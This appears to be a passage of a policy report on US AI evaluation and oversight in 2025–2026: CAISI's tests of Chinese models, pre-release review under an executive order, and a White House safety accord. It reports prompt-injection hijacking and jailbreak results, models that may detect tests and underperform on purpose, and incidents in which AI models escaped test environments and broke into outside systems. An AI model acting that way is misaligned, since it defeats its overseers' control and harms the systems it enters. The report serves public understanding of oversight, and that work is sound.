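The Wilson Center's written account of its audit discusses model testing in some detail but doesn't mention the DARPA programme, the hackathon or the research strategy. These three may be among the 33 actions the center could not verify.

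The White House specified no funding for any of the three actions, even as its 2026 budget request asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half, to about $3.9 billion, and NIST by about $325 million. Congress rejected most of these cuts and gave the foundation roughly $8.75 billion. Cuts as large as the White House wanted would have hurt the university researchers the plan relies on.

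The foundation has made more visible progress in giving researchers access to computing power. The Wilson Center reports that the foundation's National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations. The foundation has also funded places to try out AI in fields such as agriculture, transport and disaster response, as the plan recommended. The figures for the research resource cover all AI research, so they don't show how much of the support went to safety.

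### What CAISI is and what it can do

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and turned it towards national security and competition with China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the center's tasks, including assessing what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign AI, and whether foreign models have security flaws or spread foreign influence. CAISI is also the main government contact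 for companies that want help with testing.

The new remit stressed "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. That's a reasonable priority for a small organisation, but it leaves less room for dangers that are harder to demonstrate in advance. None of the evaluations of Chinese models that CAISI has published since then tests whether a model would deceive its developer or try to escape control.

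The centre got a third name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its published evaluations all carry the older name.

More developers have signed agreements with CAISI under Trump. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to unreleased models. Carvao writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the agreements also allow tests after release, and that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

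All of this still depends on the companies' consent. If CAISI found something alarming, it could warn the developer and other parts of the government but couldn't block the release. The testing framework that followed the June 2026 order is also voluntary.

CAISI's budget is also small for its job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Energy Department awarded nearly 16 times CAISI's annual budget in a single round of Genesis Mission funding.

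Its leadership has been unstable as well. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

The White House has meanwhile taken a more direct part in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios of OSTP and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI around April. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

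### One evaluation, step by step

In summer 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow:

1. The testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. Z.ai therefore couldn't see the questions or substitute a better-behaved model.
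2. They repeated two public tests for which Z.ai had reported scores, and got matching results. This made it unlikely that a mistake in their set-up was holding the model back.
3. They gave the model nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. On some of these it worked as an agent, meaning that it could use tools and take many steps, within a fixed budget.
4. They gave American models the same tasks through the companies' cloud services.
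5. They ran separate tests of whether attackers could hijack the model and whether it would help with dangerous requests.
6. They combined the scores on the capability tasks into a single number for each model.

American companies usually run their models with extra filters that block dangerous requests. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with those filters off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The public can't get these versions, so these tests depended on the two companies' cooperation. CAISI turned the filters back on to test how well the American models resisted misuse. It added no filters to the Chinese models, because people who download and run them get none by default.

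These are some of the capability results, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's code engine into working attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
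| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 98.6 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |

The models now score nearly the same on the last two tests. GLM-5.2 scored slightly above Opus 4.8 on both, although Opus was far better at rewriting programs. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its exam results would have thought it was as good as the best American models.

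CAISI (2026) published the assessment on July 17, nine days after completing it and a month after Z.ai released the weights. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the assessment could inform users and other agencies but could not affect the release.

### How the scores become months

CAISI combines results with a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

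*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

If a model's capability (*θ*) equals a task's difficulty (*δ*), the model has a one-half chance of solving the task. A computer searches for the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the successes and failures. CAISI then puts capability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving any given task by ten.

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points in its evaluation, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. So on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI also measures the gap in time. The best American models had reached 800 points about eight months earlier.

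The method is simple and can compare models that weren't all given the same tests. However, it assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. A model that is very good at mathematics and poor at hacking doesn't fit that assumption well, and its single score will depend on how much weight the testers give each subject. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight in the DeepSeek evaluation. For someone worried mainly about cyberattacks, the hacking results are more useful on their own, and CAISI fit a separate cyber scale for GLM-5.2.

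### What the published evaluations found

The first big evaluation since the plan's release appeared on September 30, 2025. NIST reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar work.

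The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. With a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

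TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service. A company that builds a product on DeepSeek could add protections that CAISI didn't test, but the results apply well to the many people who run open models without adding any.

Lutnick said the report showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation was more useful than his summary because it identified specific weaknesses that a developer could fix.

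DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was much closer to the American models. It was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, in DeepSeek's own results, but level with GPT-5, then eight months old, in CAISI's. The results differed because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests, and CAISI had committed to its set before seeing the results.

V4 did worst on tests that its developer was least likely to have trained it on. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. On a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen, it scored 46% against 79%. This pattern suggests that V4's scores on well-known public tests somewhat overstate its ability. But V4 also trailed badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so part of the gap probably reflects a real weakness on long and difficult tasks.

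This time the Chinese model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of the seven tests that CAISI could compare. CAISI published this result even though it contradicted Lutnick's claims about American dominance, which is some evidence that CAISI was independent at the time.

None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed models.

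GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building actual attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. Because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals altogether, CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easy misuse would be.

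### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. A CAISI report published six days earlier put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points between models don't mean much. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

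The other test was an imitation company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who has already got into the network has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The average results were:

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The two best closed models had finished it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

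Real networks are harder in some respects than this one, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its designers had built in. The institutes also ran only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They called the assessment preliminary, which seems right. It was also probably the most timely one, because it gave people warning about the model before the planned release of its weights.

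### Is the American lead shrinking?

CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones in the spring of 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025, a gap of roughly six months. In hacking, it matched an American model from February, a gap of about four months.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's institute also found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is the institute's. These estimates are rough, and one strong release can change them. They also can't include models that American companies have not released, so America's real technical lead may be longer.

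Safety depends more on how soon a dangerous ability becomes available in a model that anyone can download and alter. If a new hacking ability reaches such a model four months after a closed model first shows it, defenders have about four months to prepare for attackers who can use it without filters. This is the "preview" that the White House hoped American leadership would give, and CAISI's tests are one of the few public ways to estimate how long it lasts.

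### Testing for Chinese government talking points

The plan also told CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI asks a model about subjects such as those that Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls "politically sensitive", then counts how many of the party's claims the answers repeat. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did. The ratio alone doesn't show how common such answers were.

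In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in four languages, and the results were more informative. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as the most censored DeepSeek model. The figure was 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so a tester using only English would have seen little of the censorship. These percentages are not comparable with the September ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then.

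This matters to a government choosing models for its schools or ministries, but it has little to do with preventing serious harm. A model could score perfectly on it and still help someone attack a hospital.

### Better ways to measure danger

The plan has agencies support "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", and recent work shows why this research is needed. Exam scores measure how much a model knows, but a government also needs to know how much the model would help someone who wants to do harm, which researchers call "uplift". Studies usually measure this by giving one group of volunteers a model and another group only ordinary tools, such as web search, and comparing how far they get. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the result depends on who takes part and how long they have. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* invited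 comments on draft guidance until February 22.

CAISI has also worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, on a benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two-thirds correctly.

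The models' refusal behaviour was more worrying than their scores, because they often recognised that a question could be dangerous and then answered it anyway. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A model that improves at chemistry therefore won't necessarily get better at deciding when to help.

Scale kept the questions private because models can learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, thinks governments should have their own tests for this reason. Scale has a commercial interest because it would like to build more of them, but the DeepSeek V4 results support the point. Because the questions are private, though, outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

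Other NIST work is less directly about danger. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a programme that will first test AI for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST has also published a review of how organisations monitor AI after they start using it.

The United States still belongs to the international network of government testing institutes, which, like CAISI, has dropped "safety" from its name. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on good practice in July. Shared methods would make it easier for one country to trust another's results and avoid repeating the tests.

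### Results the public cannot see

The detailed reports CAISI has published since the plan are about Chinese models. It has tested many other models, including American ones before release, but has not published reports on them comparable to those from 2024. Some of CAISI's best public figures on American models are the comparison scores in its report on GLM-5.2.

It then became less certain that results on any country's models would be published. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results still appeared in July. In August, according to ABC News, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by November the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST published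 its draft on measuring uplift later that month, so the halt seems to apply more to results on particular models than to methods.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by outside firms they have chosen. This slightly overstates the problem, since CAISI also tests models, but customers, state officials and independent researchers who can't see CAISI's results still have to rely largely on the developers' accounts.

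The rules for testing are also partly secret. The administration withheld key documents on its voluntary testing framework from a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may act differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test and real conversations and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people, and models have become far more capable since then.

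This would affect some of CAISI's results more than others. It's hard to fake a working attack on Chrome, so a high score on ExploitBench is good evidence of ability. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because a model could in principle underperform on purpose. The effect would be greatest on tests of refusals and hijacking. CAISI runs its hijacking tests in a simulated office with invented emails and calendars, and a model that noticed this might be more careful than it would be in a real office.

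CAISI runs open models on its own servers, which prevents the developer from interfering, but the model could still recognise the test. Interpretability research might eventually help, because a tester who could see what a model was computing would rely less on its behaviour during the test. This is a good reason to fund the plan's research actions as well as CAISI's testing.

### Whether anyone uses the findings

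The White House wanted regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and NIST to help agencies run their own tests. The Wilson Center found in August 2026 that CAISI had a working evaluation function, but that the public record didn't show how agencies used its findings in buying AI, protecting infrastructure or any other work. It attributed this partly to confusion within the industry about what benchmarks are good for.

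The most promising link between federal testing and purchasing is an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration. NIST says CAISI will support evaluation when agencies acquire AI through USAi, the shared platform for trying out models. If an official comparing two models could see how easily each can be hijacked, CAISI's work would affect which developer gets the contract. CAISI would then have some influence over companies without any new legal power.

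### What CAISI's defenders say

Critics of moving CAISI closer to the White House fear that political officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. ABC News quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants nonpartisan experts to do this work because AI could either greatly improve people's lives or do the opposite. Others answer that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since an office with $10 million and no permanent director is easy to ignore, and a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it.

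CAISI's lack of power may also be useful, since companies might be more willing to share unreleased models, and versions without filters, with testers who can't punish them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which it might be slower to do for a regulator. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that the voluntary approach gives the government access to models. That access would be least dependable when it matters most, which is when a developer suspects its model would do badly.

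There are also reasonable arguments for secrecy. A detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks would help criminals, and developers might share less if every weakness became public. But CAISI published the Kimi K3 results without giving instructions for an attack, and it could do the same for American models once their developers have had time to fix the problems. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, in a statement that Carvao quotes. People outside the government can't easily judge whether the measurements are independent or rigorous without reading them.

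## Government review before release and the companies' accord

In the July 2025 plan, the White House left developers to decide whether and how to release a model. Less than a year later, Trump signed an order inviting them to show their most capable models to the government before release. In September 2026, six companies signed a page of safety promises at the White House. Both the review and the promises are voluntary. Trump still opposed new regulation, but models had become much better at breaking into computers, and some had done it without being asked.

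### The alarm over Mythos

In early May 2026, the American press reported that officials were considering a federal review of new AI models before release. The newsletter Superintelligence, which collected the reports, said Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the idea. Officials were looking at an arrangement like Britain's, in which a government institute tests new models by agreement with their developers.

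In CAISI's tests that summer, Mythos Preview was clearly the best of the models compared at turning known software flaws into working attacks, which gives an idea of what worried them. Such a model can help companies find flaws in their own software, but it can also help criminals find them first. A review before release is one way to give companies time to fix those flaws before criminals can use the model.

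The idea was awkward for a president who had ended Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office. But politicians on the left and right were paying more attention to AI safety in the weeks before Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

Trump postponed signing an executive order on the subject in May, then signed it on June 2. The request for early access from developers fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the final order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That is a big concession. CAISI later estimated that the best Chinese open model was about four months behind American ones in hacking, so a 90-day wait could have erased most of American developers' lead in the market.

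### How the review works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. The White House put the review of new models in section 3. Trump gave three bodies 60 days to set it up: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The process has five steps:

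1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
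5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and Trump didn't specify how long the partners' head start would last. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month for a covered model. He also set no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could offer it two days.

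Thirty days is probably enough for testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, and it needed only a week to produce a preliminary report on Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. But thirty days leaves little time to fix a serious fault and test the model again.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense up to a point. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models on them, and a published list of what the government tests for might help attackers. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't judge whether the NSA director has set a sensible threshold or applies it equally to every company.

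The order has no instructions for handling a model that does alarmingly well on the tests. Officials could ask the developer to wait or to add protections, but the developer could refuse. The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping make a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements with developers.

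Trump specified that nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore can't use the order to turn the review into a licence, though Congress could still create one.

Companies may feel some pressure to take part anyway. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Skadden, warns that a developer that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner. It advises developers to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules and to get security clearances for staff who will deal with the classified tests.

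Levi and colleagues also see continuity with Biden, who in 2023 got leading developers to promise to test their systems before release. They report that some commentators liked the measured approach of Trump's order, while others feared it would lead to stricter regulation or thought a voluntary review was too weak for the threat.

### The framework nobody outside has read

The 60 days ended on Saturday, August 1. On Monday, August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published the framework and has withheld key documents from the nonprofit that sued for them.

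The most useful account of the reviews is *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Curi's sources said the Commerce Department manages the reviews and had already used them for top models from Anthropic and OpenAI and, by early October, Google. She did not name Meta or xAI, though xAI had agreed in the spring to give CAISI early access to its models.

The Commerce Department's role is a little surprising, because Trump's order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and only had them consult Commerce. But CAISI is part of Commerce and already had agreements with the developers. If the reviews draw on those agreements, they could cover more than hacking. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether they do, or whether a review has ever delayed or changed a release.

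### An export control on an Anthropic model

The promise not to create a licence applies only to section 3 of the order. It doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. In June 2026, the month Trump signed the order, the government put a temporary export control on an Anthropic model.

The usual legal basis for export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive software or technology abroad. This requirement can also apply when a foreign employee gets access to the technology inside the United States. The department can impose it by writing to a single company, without first publishing a rule or asking for public comment. A company that disobeys risks large fines, and people who deliberately break the rules can go to prison.

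This kind of control is a crude way to improve safety. It limits who can get a model, but it doesn't make the model safer or address misuse by Americans. Yet it could come close to a ban on release for a developer with customers and staff from many countries.

It also changes what "voluntary" means, because a developer that shares a model with Commerce is sharing it with the department that normally administers export controls. That might encourage cooperation, since a company would rather settle a problem quietly than receive an order. It might also make a company reluctant to show officials results that could lead to an order. Under a law with published criteria and a right of appeal, developers would at least know in advance what could trigger a restriction.

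### The accord

Over the summer, companies disclosed that their models had got out of control during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also reported incidents. An OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face after bypassing a mechanism meant to keep it off the web, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. A government review shortly before release can't prevent accidents like these, because they happen while the company is still testing.

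On September 29, Trump hosted leading AI executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The people who signed for the companies were:

- Sundar Pichai for Google;
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic;
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta;
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI;
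- Elon Musk for xAI;
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes AI chips.

Trump signed too. Microsoft, which has an early-access agreement with CAISI, is not among the signatories.

The text takes up one page, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives it almost in full. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
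2. **An internal team.** A team inside the company checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

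The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

This goes further than the June order because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and because it applies during training, before the order's review begins. It also covers alignment as researchers use the term, which the plan did not.

The design resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. But in accounting, the law requires the main checks, auditors follow detailed standards, and a regulator inspects the larger audit firms. AI auditing is far less developed. Deutscher mentions one attempt at a standard, which the startup AIUC released in 2025 with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American firms. The accord doesn't commit the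 companies to this or any other standard.

Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company could therefore pass with a filter designed to stop only the crudest requests for help with a weapon. A tougher accord would have required auditors to assess whether the controls are good enough for the danger.

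The fourth layer depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so if directors overruled him on a release, he could vote them out at the next board election.

The accord has no deadline, enforcer or penalty, so a company that hires no auditor faces no consequences under it. Companies that do hire auditors don't have to publish the findings or send them to the government. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei, who has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

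Deutscher noted that the leading companies already had much of the first layer of controls. The accord should therefore make the most difference at companies that had no outside auditor or independent board committee.

Two existing laws might make the promises partly enforceable. Under SB 53, California could seek a penalty from a large developer that wrote the four layers into its published safety framework and then dropped them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive their customers, as it has over broken privacy promises, and it might bring a similar case against a company that advertised an independent audit it never had. Both laws depend on an official deciding to bring a case, and companies can avoid the SB 53 penalty by keeping their accord commitments out of their frameworks.

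### The 120-day task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after the accord. Its leader is intelligence director Jay Clayton, whom the press calls Trump's "AI czar". The first reports differed on who leads it with him. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named the chairman of the FTC, while Curi described Scott Kupor as a co-chair two days later. Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. He was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that argued against state AI laws on constitutional grounds.

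The group has 120 days to make recommendations to Trump. It began work in mid-October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so its deadline is around the middle of February 2027. It plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Kupor told Curi that he would start with the energy, manufacturing, security and finance industries.

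The task force's clearest product so far is a demand, made as it started work, that AI companies report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The plan included no duty to report incidents, so the demand is a change of position. But a presidential task force can't fine anyone, and a company that doesn't report breaks no federal reporting law. California's rule, by contrast, has deadlines and penalties.

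The members want different amounts of oversight. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, are wary of anything that could slow development or reduce competition. Clayton's experience may help, since his main job is to coordinate intelligence agencies that guard their independence. Kupor said everyone agrees with the president that "we need to win", but that shared goal doesn't resolve most of their disagreements.

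Kupor suggested that one outcome could be dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. That would suit AI used in medicine or banking, where a regulator already knows the field. It would suit frontier models less well, because the same model can write a prescription summary and attack a power company, so no single industry regulator would be responsible for it.

### Would fixed rules be out of date at once?

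Kupor thinks the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. CAISI's results partly support this, since the models it compared in July scored nearly the same on science and mathematics exams but differed widely in hacking ability. If Congress had used such exams in 2024 to decide which models needed a review, the law would now require one for nearly every strong model and would not help identify the dangerous ones.

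A threshold based on the number of operations used in training, like those Biden and California set, has a similar weakness. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold.

This is a good argument against putting technical numbers in a statute, but a weaker one against having a statute at all. Congress could make the review compulsory and let an agency adjust the threshold, as the NSA director already can under the June order. Most of the accord, such as the duty to have an outside auditor, would not become obsolete when better models come out. The signatories wrote that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

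Sacks and Michael's worry about competition deserves more weight, because an approval process would burden new companies most. Lawmakers can limit this problem by exempting small developers, as California did, but the exemption would also cover a small developer with a very capable model.

Relying on promises is risky because companies find them harder to keep once they become expensive. If an auditor finds a serious flaw in a finished model a week before a competitor's release, the company can delay, lose customers and perhaps investors, and hope that its competitor would do the same. Or it can release the model and fix the flaw later. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams cut safety for similar reasons, even though every team considers a disaster the worst outcome.

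The sums at stake make it harder for companies to delay a release. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's outside auditor and board committee might have helped, since someone other than the executives would have seen the warnings, but the executives would have been free to leave both out.

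Some evidence points the other way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That step is costly and no law required it, though it delays a share sale rather than a model.

Officials also have a theory of how self-policing could work without a new law. Kupor and others told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of government oversight. Once an auditor has warned the directors in writing, they can't easily claim ignorance. Investors may be able to sue if the company meanwhile tells them that its controls work.

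This could be a strong incentive for a company whose shares the public can buy, but it has two large gaps. A company can protect itself by disclosing the danger, and Anthropic's prospectus already warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law also compensates only investors who lose money because a company misled them, not patients at a hospital that an AI model has shut down, and it gives the company no reason to prevent harm that does not lower its share price.

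Neither the accord nor the government's review covers the Chinese developers whose open-weight models CAISI found to be months behind. A binding American law wouldn't stop them from releasing a model abroad either. But the most capable models were American in 2026, so an American rule would cover the models in which new dangers appear first.

### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Transformer compared three major frontier-AI proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

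| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who has revised it | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

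Schiff's bill is the furthest from the June order because it would create the kind of preclearance that Trump ruled out. The main practical difference from Trahan's bill is that developers would have to wait for a decision, however long the government took. Trahan's would let them go ahead unless the regulator stepped in, so an understaffed regulator would tend to let models through. Either bill would require many more people than CAISI can employ on $10 million a year.

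Trahan's version is also the most flexible, because a regulator could respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. But developers would know less in advance about what might get a model blocked.

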